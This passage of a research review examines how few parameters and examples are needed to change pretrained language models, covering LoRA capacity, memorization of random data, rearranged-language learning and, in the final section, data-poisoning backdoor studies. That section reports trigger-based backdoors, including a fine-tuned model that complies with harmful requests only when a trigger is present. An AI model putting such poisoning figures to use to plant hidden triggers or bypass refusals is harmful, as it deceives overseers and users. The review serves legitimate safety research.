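Theory can also address the opposite extreme from these ordinary tasks, where the target is another network with arbitrary weights. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) starts with the simplest case, a frozen network that just multiplies its input by L matrices in turn. The target is a single matrix, and E is the difference between the target and the product of the frozen matrices. If every layer gets an adapter of rank R, then under mild conditions the best adapters cancel the R × L largest components of E and leave the rest as error. With 32 layers, rank-1 adapters can cancel the 32 largest components, and if E has 4,096 components, an exact match takes rank 128 in every layer.

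Zeng and Lee prove that adapters can turn one transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, into any other of the same size, again under mild conditions. A rank of half the embedding size (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) is enough. If the embedding size is 4,096, the rank is 2,048, and an adapter of that rank for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has exactly as many parameters as the matrix. The guarantee for arbitrary targets therefore involves training no fewer parameters than full fine-tuning.

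This result weakens one version of the reach claim. If some transformer of the same size could pursue a goal, then adapters exist that would make the pretrained model pursue it, so the form of the adapter does not rule the goal out. But the proof doesn't show that training would find those adapters, or that a strange goal needs a high rank. Many different networks can produce the same behavior, and some of them may be close to the pretrained model even if the behavior looks strange to a person.

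### What the parameter count leaves out

Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, so they can select among at most 2^208 versions of the model. They work only in combination with the other 7.6 billion parameters, which provide the ability to read word problems and do arithmetic. The frozen model also provides U, Σ and V, which make the adapter act along directions that the model already uses heavily. Zhu, Alur and Kang count the frozen weights and everything derived from them as zero bits when they calculate an adapter's size, as conditional task complexity does.

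They count the random tables as zero bits too, because a short seed fixed before training generates all of them. Tables drawn without regard to the task contain no information about it, unless someone tries many draws and keeps the best. Choosing the best of 1,000 draws would add about 10 bits. Li and colleagues found little difference between lucky and unlucky draws. But the tables do affect what a parameter can do. A single TinyLoRA parameter can shift every matrix in the model at once, so training can set very few values and still change much of the model.

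The main limitation for the resource claim is that nearly all the tasks were natural ones. People write constantly about arithmetic, paraphrase, programming and databases. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to change how high a robot holds an object while carrying it, but even that experiment starts from a model that already carries objects. The low parameter counts show that pretrained models are close to such tasks. They may be just as close to many odd behaviors that nobody has measured in this way.

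Size alone rules out only random content, since the random table's 1.65 million bits cannot fit into 208. The three-token trigger (50 bits) and the sum of ten sensor readings (78 bits) would fit, but there may be no setting of 13 particular random directions that produces either behavior. The digits experiment of Li and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison because it applied one method to natural and arbitrary targets, but its networks had no pretraining. The corresponding test for language models would measure a natural and an odd target on the same pretrained model, with the same training method and threshold.

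## How much it costs to learn random data

Random data is the extreme case of a target for which a model has no concept. Nothing a model learned in pretraining helps it predict a coin flip, so it can reproduce a series of flips only by memorizing them. Training on random data is therefore the cleanest way to measure how many parameters and how much training time memorization takes. This matters for instilling goals because an odd goal may include arbitrary details, such as a trigger phrase, that a model can only memorize.

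### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took 50,000 small training images in ten classes and replaced each image's label with a random one. They trained image classifiers on this data with the same settings they used for the true labels. A network with 1.65 million parameters got every training label right. On new images it was right 9.78 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. On a larger set of about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a network learned 95.2 percent of the random labels.

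The experiment showed that neural networks can fit noise, so an inability to fit it cannot be why they do well on new data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this means only that the architecture of deep networks does not, by itself, explain why they generalize, not that they cannot generalize. Regularizers, which are training terms and tricks meant to discourage memorization, did not explain it either. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), networks usually fit the random labels very well even with regularizers turned on, though one of the networks that Zhang and colleagues tried failed to learn them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

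Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor, which is the most striking result for the resource claim. But this network had ample spare capacity, since fifty thousand labels with ten possible values carry about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per parameter. In the random-slice experiments of Li and colleagues, by contrast, random labels on handwritten digits required 3.8 trained numbers each, so each number held less than 0.9 bits.

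Training time also rises steeply as random data fills more of a network's capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* found that the number of passes small transformers needed to learn random labels grew exponentially with the share of capacity the labels took up. Its fitted formula gives about 21 passes for labels that fill 5 percent of the capacity and about 3,100 for labels that fill 50 percent.

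### Counting memorized bits

To say how full a model is, one has to know how much it can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, worked out a way to measure this for language models. (Morris is also the first author of the 13-parameter experiment.) They generated sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token then carries log2(2,048) = 11 bits, and a sequence carries 704. A trained model that gives a sequence probability p can encode it in −log2 p bits, so it has memorized

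704 − (−log2 p)

bits of it. A model that still guesses evenly among the 2,048 tokens scores zero, and one that predicts every token with certainty scores 704. Because the sequences have nothing in common, the savings on one cannot come from having learned another.

Morris and colleagues trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters from random weights, for a million steps each, on increasingly large training sets. The total number of bits a model memorized across its training set rose at first and then leveled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. This was about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 of the sequences.

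Each parameter in these models takes up 16 bits of memory, so training used less than a quarter of the space. Using 32-bit parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Both figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data. They also depend on the setup. The small transformers in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, which learned a single random label for each short input, held only 0.785 bits per parameter.

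### What an adapter can hold

These figures are for models in which every parameter was free to change. An adapter works through a frozen network, which might limit what it can store. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with LoRA adapters, using the same kind of 704-bit sequences. Their main experiments used a frozen model of 2.2 million parameters that they had pretrained on Wikipedia text. It was small enough for them to train each adapter for 256,000 steps:

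| What training adjusts | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter, all layers' matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, MLP matrices only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-3 adapter, all layers' matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Rank-1 adapter, all layers' matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention matrices only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
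| 190 trained vectors placed before the input | 36,000 | 0.19 |

LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. Higher-rank adapters stored more per parameter, so total storage grew slightly faster than the rank r, roughly as r^1.13. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) also found a power law on the much larger Qwen3-8B, where the reduction in loss on memorized text grew with the adapter's rank and shrank with the length of the text.

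How much an adapter could store also depended on where it was placed. A transformer's attention matrices move information between tokens, while its MLP matrices process each token separately. With about the same number of parameters, an adapter on the MLP matrices stored 1.5 times as much as one on the attention matrices. On the larger Qwen2.5-0.5B, it stored more than four times as much, 2.27 bits per parameter against 0.53. Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter can change the prediction at a position directly, whereas an attention adapter has to act through averages over earlier tokens.

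They also tested rank-1 adapters on pretrained models closer to those that people use. The adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 550,000 parameters. After 16,000 steps it had stored 98 percent of the information in 800 sequences, 93 percent in 1,600 and 54 percent in 3,200. The last figure is easy to check:

0.54 × 3,200 × 704 ≈ 1.22 million bits
1.22 million ÷ 550,000 ≈ 2.2 bits per parameter

This agrees with the 2.22 that Tan and colleagues report. Storage was still growing when they measured it, and continuing the same run to 64,000 steps raised it to 2.53.

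### The deficit a pretrained model starts with

When Tan and colleagues doubled the number of sequences to 6,400, Qwen2.5-0.5B's measured memorization fell to zero, because a pretrained model starts out worse at encoding random sequences than a blank one. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence that a plain table could encode in 704. An adapter has to remove the extra 364 bits before any of the sequence's information counts as memorized.

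Part of the deficit may come from probability given to tokens that the sequences never use. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, and a model that gave them all equal probability would need about 1,100 bits per sequence. But the small Wikipedia model, whose vocabulary consists of exactly the 2,048 tokens in the sequences, needed 1,165 bits. Having learned to predict ordinary text is therefore enough to produce a deficit of this size.

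Much of the deficit is the same for every sequence, which makes it less of an obstacle than it seems. In the run with 6,400 sequences, the adapter also reduced the number of bits needed to encode random sequences it had never seen, from 1,068 to about 840. It had learned what random sequences are like in general, which takes little information, but had not yet learned any particular sequence well enough for it to count as stored. A larger deficit also did not always mean less storage. Pythia-410M started with a deficit of 331 bits, slightly below Qwen2.5-0.5B's, yet its rank-1 adapter stored only 1.32 bits per parameter.

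### A capacity wall or too little training

Tan and colleagues' results suggest that even a modest adapter can store a lot of random data. An experiment in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) seems to contradict this. Sahasrabudhe generated 40,000 pairs of random eight-character strings of letters and digits, and trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to produce one string of a pair when shown the other. In the simplest version, every string belonged to only one pair. In the others, five or eight strings shared a partner. The forward task was to produce the shared partner when shown one of these strings. In the inverse task, the model was shown the shared partner and had to spread its probability evenly over the five or eight strings paired with it.

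Sahasrabudhe reports excess loss, which is the loss at the end of training minus the lowest loss any model could reach, so a perfect score is zero. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Task | Random starting weights | Pretrained, full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One to one, forward | 3.60 | 3.03 | – | – | – |
| One to one, inverse | 3.60 | 3.04 | – | – | – |
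| Five share a partner, forward | 0.91 | 1.41 | 4.97 | 2.03 | 1.82 |
| Five share a partner, inverse | 2.07 | 1.47 | 3.45 | 3.24 | 3.15 |
| Eight share a partner, forward | 0.67 | 1.17 | 4.85 | 1.66 | 1.60 |
| Eight share a partner, inverse | 1.57 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 2.77 | 2.67 |

LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on every task where Sahasrabudhe tried both, even at rank 256, and its relative performance was worst on the inverse tasks. Sahasrabudhe calls this a capacity wall.

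Lack of room is unlikely to be the explanation. The one-to-one table holds about 1.65 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-2 Small could hold around 450 million, yet full fine-tuning still left a loss of 3.03 on this table, so lack of room cannot be the reason there. The rank-256 adapter should have had enough room too. Sahasrabudhe put the adapters on the attention matrices, which gives about 14 million trainable parameters at that rank. Even at the 0.53 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured for an attention adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rank-256 adapter could hold 7.5 million bits, over four times what the task requires. Only the rank-8 adapter, with about 440,000 parameters, was plausibly too small.

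All the runs were short, however. Sahasrabudhe trained GPT-2 for 20 passes over the data. Tan and colleagues' adapter had reached 54 percent after 320 passes over its 3,200 sequences, and was still improving. The learning rate may also have been too low. Sahasrabudhe used 0.0001 for rank 8 and at most 0.001 for the higher ranks. Tan and colleagues found that raising the rate from 0.0003 to 0.003 increased the share of bits stored in a short run from 57 to 86 percent.

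Sahasrabudhe's best evidence for a wall is that the adapter's loss on the inverse task stopped falling early. But a loss can level off well before memorization has finished, or even started. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (Speicher, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trained pretrained models on random strings of letters and found that most went through two phases. In the guessing phase, a model learned which letters the string contained, and its accuracy then stayed at the level of random guessing for a while. It learned their order only in the memorization phase.

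The LoRA runs appear to have ended near the start of that second phase. The losses appear to be averages per token. Eight random symbols carry 28.7 nats, and GPT-2 probably splits them into five or six tokens, so guessing would give a loss of around 5 nats per token. The rank-256 adapter's total loss on the inverse tasks was 4.75, so it had hardly begun to memorize the strings. This suggests that slow training explains most of the failure to learn them. A run of several hundred passes with a higher learning rate would settle the question.

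The number of bits to learn also explains some of the difference between the two directions. When five strings share a partner, the forward task has only 8,000 different answers, and its table takes about 740,000 bits. The inverse task has 40,000 different answers, and its table takes about 1.6 million bits. Subtracting the lowest possible loss does not correct for this, because that loss measures what stays unpredictable after learning, not how much there is to learn.

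### Storing noise in a thousand numbers

Stevens and Su (2023) tested the other extreme in *Memorization for Good*, with very few trainable numbers and very little noise. They wanted to use a language model for encryption. The sender trains the model until it reproduces a message exactly, then transmits only the trained numbers. To keep these few, Stevens and Su trained GPT-2 Small in a random slice, the method Li and colleagues had used to measure intrinsic dimension. Only someone who knows the slice can rebuild the model and read the message.

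With 1,000 trainable numbers, GPT-2 memorized 100-token messages of random bytes in under 1,000 passes. If each token stands for one byte, such a message carries about 800 bits, or 0.8 bits per trainable number. The same method gave a similar figure for random labels on handwritten digits.

Familiar text took fewer passes to memorize. News articles took the fewest, followed by abstracts of medical papers and then random English words. Among the news articles and abstracts, those that GPT-2 gave a higher probability before training also took fewer passes. This would be expected if training has to store only the part of a text that the model can't already predict, and it supports using initial probability as a rough guide to how much training a single text needs.

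Adding parameters mainly sped up the harder cases. With 10,000 trainable parameters, a 3,000-token news text took 1,673 passes to learn, and with 100,000 it took 184. For a 1,000-token text, the same increase only reduced the number of passes from 58 to 45. As with the random labels, training is slow when the content nearly fills the parameters' capacity, and once there is enough capacity, adding more helps little.

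### Does pretraining help a model store noise?

In these experiments, pretraining mostly helped models learn random data, despite the deficit and even though pretraining contains nothing about such data. Stevens and Su found that pretrained GPT-2 could efficiently memorize messages when 1,000 numbers were trainable, while GPT-2 with random weights could not. Speicher and colleagues found that pretrained models memorized random strings faster than untrained ones. In Sahasrabudhe's experiment, pretraining lowered the loss on both one-to-one tasks and both of the harder inverse tasks. It raised the loss on the two forward tasks with shared partners, which Sahasrabudhe emphasizes in describing pretrained weights as less adaptable.

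Tan and colleagues at first also found a large advantage for pretraining. The same rank-16 adapter stored 2.80 bits per parameter on their Wikipedia model and 0.71 on a copy with random weights. But they traced this difference to the scale of the model's output. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With any adapter on the random copy, no score could rise above about 3.8 while the others stayed near zero, so no token could get a probability above about 2 percent. Pretraining had increased the possible range of scores. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that multiplied all the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random copy and 2.96 on the pretrained model. Across five kinds of adapter, the random copy now stored 2 to 31 percent more than the pretrained model.

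Output scale explains this result but probably not the others. Stevens and Su stopped training when the correct token had the highest score at every position, and multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change which is highest. The limit also depends on the width of the network. GPT-2 Small is four times as wide as Tan and colleagues' model, and by the same calculation its usual random starting weights would let a single token reach a probability of about 99 percent. Speicher and colleagues trained all the weights, so training could increase the output scale of their untrained models.

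A better explanation is that the experiments measured different things. Tan and colleagues measured how much an adapter could store after long training, and pretraining did not increase it. Speicher and colleagues, and Stevens and Su, mostly measured how quickly a model learned, and pretraining sped this up. A pretrained model may already have ways of looking up what followed a given stretch of text that it can reuse on random data. For instance, Speicher and colleagues found that pretrained models could recall most of a memorized string from a short preceding stretch, as long as the earlier text contained the same mix of letters. Untrained models needed a longer stretch.

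This explanation doesn't account for the results on the forward tasks with shared partners. Those results may reflect real interference from pretraining, as Sahasrabudhe suggests, or they may arise only because the same learning rate was used for both kinds of starting weights.

Earlier training on noise can make later training easier or harder. Pythia-1B took 29 passes to memorize a string of 1,024 random letters with 99 percent accuracy, but only 8 after it had memorized 15 other strings. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training image networks on random labels can speed up later training on new images, but can also hurt it if the later layers become too specialized. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), networks repeatedly trained on new random labels became steadily harder to train, especially when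 a large share of the labels changed each time.

### The cost of a small random target

A LoRA adapter needs roughly one trainable parameter for every two or three random bits it stores. At 2 bits per parameter, a three-token trigger of 50 bits would need about 25 parameters, and the table of 40,000 random strings needs about 830,000. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, of random data.

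Training time follows the number of bits less closely. Speicher and colleagues' models needed more passes to memorize longer random strings, but among strings of the same length, they memorized those with more information per letter faster. A string of 1,024 letters drawn from the whole alphabet carries about 4,800 bits, and one made only of a's and b's carries 1,024. Pythia-1B memorized the first in 29 passes but had not fully memorized the second after 100. One possible reason is that short stretches of a two-letter string keep recurring, so they do little to help the model tell where it is in the string. Speicher and colleagues are not sure of this, because strings designed to make short stretches more informative were no easier to learn.

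Memorizing a few thousand random bits takes very little training, since 29 passes over a single string are only 29 updates to the weights. However, Pythia-1B gradually forgot old strings as it learned new ones, and training on one random string alone could make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Mixing the string into ordinary text prevented this, but the model then took longer to memorize it. These results apply to supervised training, but reinforcement learning stored none of the identifiers that Tan and colleagues planted.

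Arbitrary details are therefore unlikely to make an unnatural goal hard to instill, unless there are hundreds of thousands of them. If the goal is hard to instill, it is more likely because the model has to learn to compute something unfamiliar. Experiments with random strings cannot measure that difficulty, because the strings give the model nothing to compute.

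## Learning regular but unfamiliar patterns

To measure how hard an unfamiliar computation is to learn, researchers need patterns that follow a rule found in no human text. Most of the evidence comes from "impossible languages", which they make by rearranging real text in ways not found in any known human language.

The experiments grew out of a dispute in linguistics. Noam Chomsky and others argued that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, so we can learn nothing from them about how people learn to speak. The resource claim depends on how much harder the rearranged text is for a model to learn, not on who is right about human learning.

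### Rearranged English

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, applied a range of rules to BabyLM, a collection of English text meant to resemble what a child hears. Four of the rules would change "the old dog sleeps by the door" as follows, if each word were one token:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Full reversal | door the by sleeps dog old the |
| Even-odd: every other token, then the rest | the dog by door old sleeps the |
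| Fixed shuffle: one arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | by old door the the dog sleeps |
| Random shuffle: a new arbitrary order for every sentence | different each time |

The researchers trained GPT-2 Small from random weights on each version and measured its perplexity on new sentences. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Unaltered English had lower perplexity than every shuffled version throughout training. Random shuffles had the highest perplexity, followed by fixed shuffles. Shuffles within small windows were easier to learn, especially when the window was smaller. Reversed English had a perplexity much closer to that of ordinary English.

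In another set of rules, a marker showed whether the verb was singular or plural. The control rule put the marker right after the verb, while two altered rules put it four tokens or four words later, so the model had to count. The GPT-2 models trained on each rule all learned to expect the marker in the right place, though less reliably when they had to count. To see how, Kallini and colleagues took internal activations from a sentence with a plural subject and inserted them into the same sentence with a singular subject. In all three models, the information about the subject stayed at the subject's position until about the third layer, then moved to the last token before the marker. GPT-2 therefore used the same mechanism for the counting rules as for the ordinary one, but took longer to develop it.

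### Random or merely unfamiliar

Bowers and Mitchell (2025) object in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the hardest languages in this experiment are simply more random or more complex than English. A random shuffle leaves no order to learn, and a fixed shuffle amounts to a separate language for every sentence length. They point out that GPT-2 learned several of the other variants almost as easily as English.

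The objection holds for random shuffles. Ten different tokens can appear in 10! orders, so a random order adds about 22 bits to a ten-token sentence, far more than English word order does. Even a perfect predictor would therefore have a higher perplexity on randomly shuffled English. But a reversible rule leaves the total information in each sentence unchanged, so a perfect predictor would do equally well on English, reversed English and English with a fixed shuffle. Any gap in a model's performance between these reflects what the model has failed to learn.

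A fixed shuffle also takes little memory. One order for every sentence length up to 30 tokens takes about 1,400 bits, which an adapter could store in under a thousand parameters. The hard part is probably using the order to predict the next token. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has a bias toward *information locality*, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. A fixed shuffle scatters neighboring words that reversal would keep together.

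Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, challenge the finding itself. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The original was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce, and most of the learning curves nearly coincided. In seven of the nine languages, the original had no advantage over the fully reversed version. Differences between languages were much larger than those between a language and its altered versions.

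This count gives tiny and large differences equal weight, and some of the changes were mild, such as swapping the first and third tokens. Ziv and colleagues also used a different tokenizer and training schedule from Kallini and colleagues, and they acknowledge that such choices could affect the results. Reversal is not always easy to learn. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found it the hardest of their conditions for GPT-2, though they trained only one model per condition.

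In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), two of Kallini's coauthors reply that every altered version in the original study was harder to learn than English. They describe the model's biases as soft constraints that make some languages harder to learn without ruling them out. On that description, the experiments are relevant to the resource claim but don't support the reach claim. Both sides' data suggest that simple rules that keep related words together usually add little difficulty.

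### Larger, pretrained models

All these models were small and started from random weights. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, fine-tuned pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters on about 10 million words of altered BabyLM text. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on an altered version than on the matching English control. In partial reversal, only the tokens after a randomly placed marker are reversed.

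| Model | Full reversal | Partial reversal | Even-odd | Fixed shuffle | Random shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 1.1% | 9.9% | 30.3% | 58.3% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −0.5% | 7.6% | 17.0% | 39.3% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.5% | 6.9% | 15.0% | 36.6% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | – | 5.5% | 13.3% | 21.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | – | 4.7% | 12.1% | 22.5% | 39.4% |
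| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | – | 2.9% | 10.1% | 17.0% | 39.3% |

The reversal result is the clearest sign that unfamiliarity alone can add very little difficulty. Although pretraining text runs forward, the Llama models predicted reversed English slightly better than the control after fine-tuning.

The gap generally shrinks as models get larger for rule-governed changes, but grows for random shuffles. Jia and colleagues attribute this to larger models relying more on meaning and less on grammar. A simpler explanation for the random shuffles is that larger models are better at using English word order, and random shuffling removes that advantage.

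The trend with size is weaker than it looks, because the models differ in much more than size. The largest drop in the fixed-shuffle gap is between GPT-2 and Llama, but Llama 3.2 had been pretrained on about 9 trillion tokens, and Jia and colleagues do not say whether their GPT-2 had been pretrained at all. The models also use different tokenizers, and because the rules rearrange tokens, each family learned a somewhat different language. Tokenizers also affect perplexity directly. On unaltered English, the smallest Qwen model had a perplexity of 2.71, against 4.58 for a Llama model twice its size. BabyLM draws on public sources such as Project Gutenberg and Simple English Wikipedia, so the Llama and Qwen models had probably been pretrained on some of the text in its normal order.

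The Qwen models are more comparable because they share a tokenizer and the same amount of pretraining. Among them, the fixed-shuffle gap stays at about 22 percent up to 7 billion parameters and falls only at 14 billion. But a model that learned nothing about the fixed order would do as badly on a fixed shuffle as on a random one, so the random shuffle serves as a baseline. Measured in bits per token instead of perplexity, the increase from the fixed shuffle is 68 percent of the increase from the random shuffle for the smallest Qwen model. This falls to 61 percent at 7 billion parameters and 47 percent at 14 billion. So larger models seem to learn more of the rule, although much of that evidence comes from a single model.

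Even the largest model still had about half the penalty of having no rule at all, although the rule takes only about 1,400 bits to write down. The even-odd rule is even shorter, a single line of code, yet every model had a larger penalty on it than on partial reversal. A short description is therefore not enough to make a pattern easy to learn. It also matters whether the computations a model already performs, such as predicting a word from its neighbors, still work on the new pattern.

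Final perplexity doesn't show how many examples a model needed. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) used far less data and invented languages instead of rearranging existing ones. Their grammars generate strings of meaningless symbols, such as digits. They fine-tuned 18 pretrained models on between 1 and 1,024 strings, then tested whether a model gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. Models with between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters performed similarly after fine-tuning, and changing the symbols made little difference. What the models learned carried over only to languages similar to the one they were trained on. The experiment didn't include a natural language for comparison, so it doesn't show how much harder the unfamiliarity made learning.

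### New names for familiar categories

An experimenter can also keep the text the same and change only the category names, for example by labeling pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar". Most such experiments use in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. A model that can follow a rule this way already has everything it needs to do so.

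In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), the ability to use meaningless labels appeared mainly in large models. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, worked out how models with 3 to 4 billion parameters do this from up to twelve examples. In the middle layers, the model attaches the category of each example sentence to the label that follows it. When it reaches the new sentence, later layers copy the labels with a matching category to the output. The same components handle other labels and categories, and they appear in models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters. The model already represents the categories, pleasant and unpleasant, so learning arbitrary names for them requires no new concept.

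Swapped labels, such as "negative" for pleasant sentences, are harder to learn because the examples contradict what the words mean. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) showed up to eight examples with swapped labels to eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. On one set of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the swapped labels 52.6 percent of the time and the normal ones 47.4 percent. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of a label, and cites an override rate of zero. But that rate is always zero, because it counts only answers that match both the normal and the swapped label. The prompt also told the model to classify each review's sentiment, so following the examples meant disobeying the instruction.

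Models learn swapped or meaningless labels better when the prompt contains more examples. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), both kinds of labels worked about as well as natural ones in two-category tasks once the prompt held 32 or more examples, but meaningless labels remained worse in tasks with many categories. An earlier study, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), usually found that models did significantly worse with swapped labels, even when examples filled the prompt.

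Training the weights gives a similar ordering. *Harnessing the Intrinsic Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) compares classifiers fine-tuned with three kinds of label. Natural label words gave the best results, followed by new words with randomly initialized representations, and then by real words assigned to the wrong categories. Even fine-tuning with the mismatched labels gave better results on average than no fine-tuning. A target that conflicts with an established association seems harder to learn than one that is merely new.

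Models handle changed input words less well than changed labels. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaced many of the words in product reviews, either consistently, so that "school" always became "apple", or with a new random word each time. With 50 examples, Llama 3.1 8B judged the reviews correctly 82.6 percent of the time under the consistent rule and 72.5 percent under the random one. On other tasks the consistent rule's advantage was usually a few points, and it was no larger for a model with 70 billion parameters. *Rashid* (2026) replaced letters rather than words. For a 26-letter alphabet, such a cipher takes only about 88 bits to specify, but the models in that study could not undo it even with step-by-step instructions. These experiments involved no fine-tuning, which might have taught the models the substitutions.

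### From patterns to goals

These results suggest that unfamiliarity alone makes a goal only slightly harder to instill when the goal is a short transformation of something the model knows and most of the model's existing computations still apply. For example, nobody has the goal of preferring the safer option in odd-numbered decisions and the riskier one in even-numbered decisions, but it combines a familiar preference with a little counting. It should be much closer in difficulty to the displaced verb markers than to a fixed shuffle.

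It is harder to predict how easily a model would learn a goal based on the sum of ten sensor readings in a chemical plant. The sum takes only 78 bits to specify, but much of what these models struggled to learn also has a short description. The goal may be easy to instill if the model already picks out and adds such readings easily. If it has to learn a new way of combining them, some of the difficulty could remain after training on millions of words, judging by the fixed shuffle.

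These experiments don't directly show that a model can learn an unfamiliar goal. Text in an impossible language gives the model the right answer at every token, whereas a goal has to guide choices in situations where nobody has supplied an answer. Rearranged English also still describes familiar things, and a sentence labeled "foo" is still pleasant, so neither experiment tests whether a model can learn something that human text never describes. A model can also predict a pattern without pursuing it, just as it can represent paperclips without trying to make them.

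## How cheaply arbitrary triggers and odd habits are trained in

Much of the evidence against the resource claim comes from computer security. A *backdoor* is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, often a meaningless phrase. The triggered caution described at the start would be a harmless example. Security researchers train backdoors into models to learn how easily an attacker could do the same by slipping *poisoned* documents into the training data. Training in a backdoor usually takes very little data, whereas it would take a lot if arbitrary targets generally required a lot of resources.

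### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of training text. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in which gibberish followed a short trigger. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

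To test for this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish is unpredictable, so its perplexity is very high. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 for every model size. With 100 documents, the models did not learn the backdoor.

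The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but backdooring them took no more poisoned documents. On the standard training schedule, the 250 documents supplied 0.0035 percent of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would mean that larger models require more poisoned documents.

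Gibberish is a crude behavior, since the model only has to stop making sense, so Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples and hardly at all on their share, which ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent. When every sample in a batch was poisoned, the model learned the switch in four weight updates, each on a batch of 1,024 samples. This held for copies from a quarter of the way through pretraining, from halfway and from near the end.

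Fine-tuning took fewer examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the switch to German from between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, with a success rate above 80 percent, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In another test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 percent of the triggered requests and refused all the untriggered ones. It also refused 93 percent of requests with a similar-looking but wrong trigger.

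These counts depend on the training settings as well as the target. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of examples needed from 90 to 20. In the Pythia experiments, packing more poisoned samples into each batch raised the number needed, and Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates. The number of examples is therefore only a rough measure of how much a model has to learn. For example, a three-token trigger is only about 50 bits of information, and every poisoned document contains it in full.

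A trainer who knew what to correct could also undo the backdoors with few examples. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on 100 examples of German questions answered in English, its German switch worked less than 30 percent of the time.

Other experiments give both lower and higher counts. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports that 20 poisoned samples among 454,000 can introduce a backdoor in a model that describes computer code. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed roughly 750 to 1,000 examples to train a more complex behavior into a model that uses software tools, again regardless of the examples' share of the training data. When there were too few ordinary examples, the behavior stopped depending on its trigger. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors require more examples. The difference between these two results suggests that they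 might, although the models and training methods also differed.

### Why a trigger costs so little

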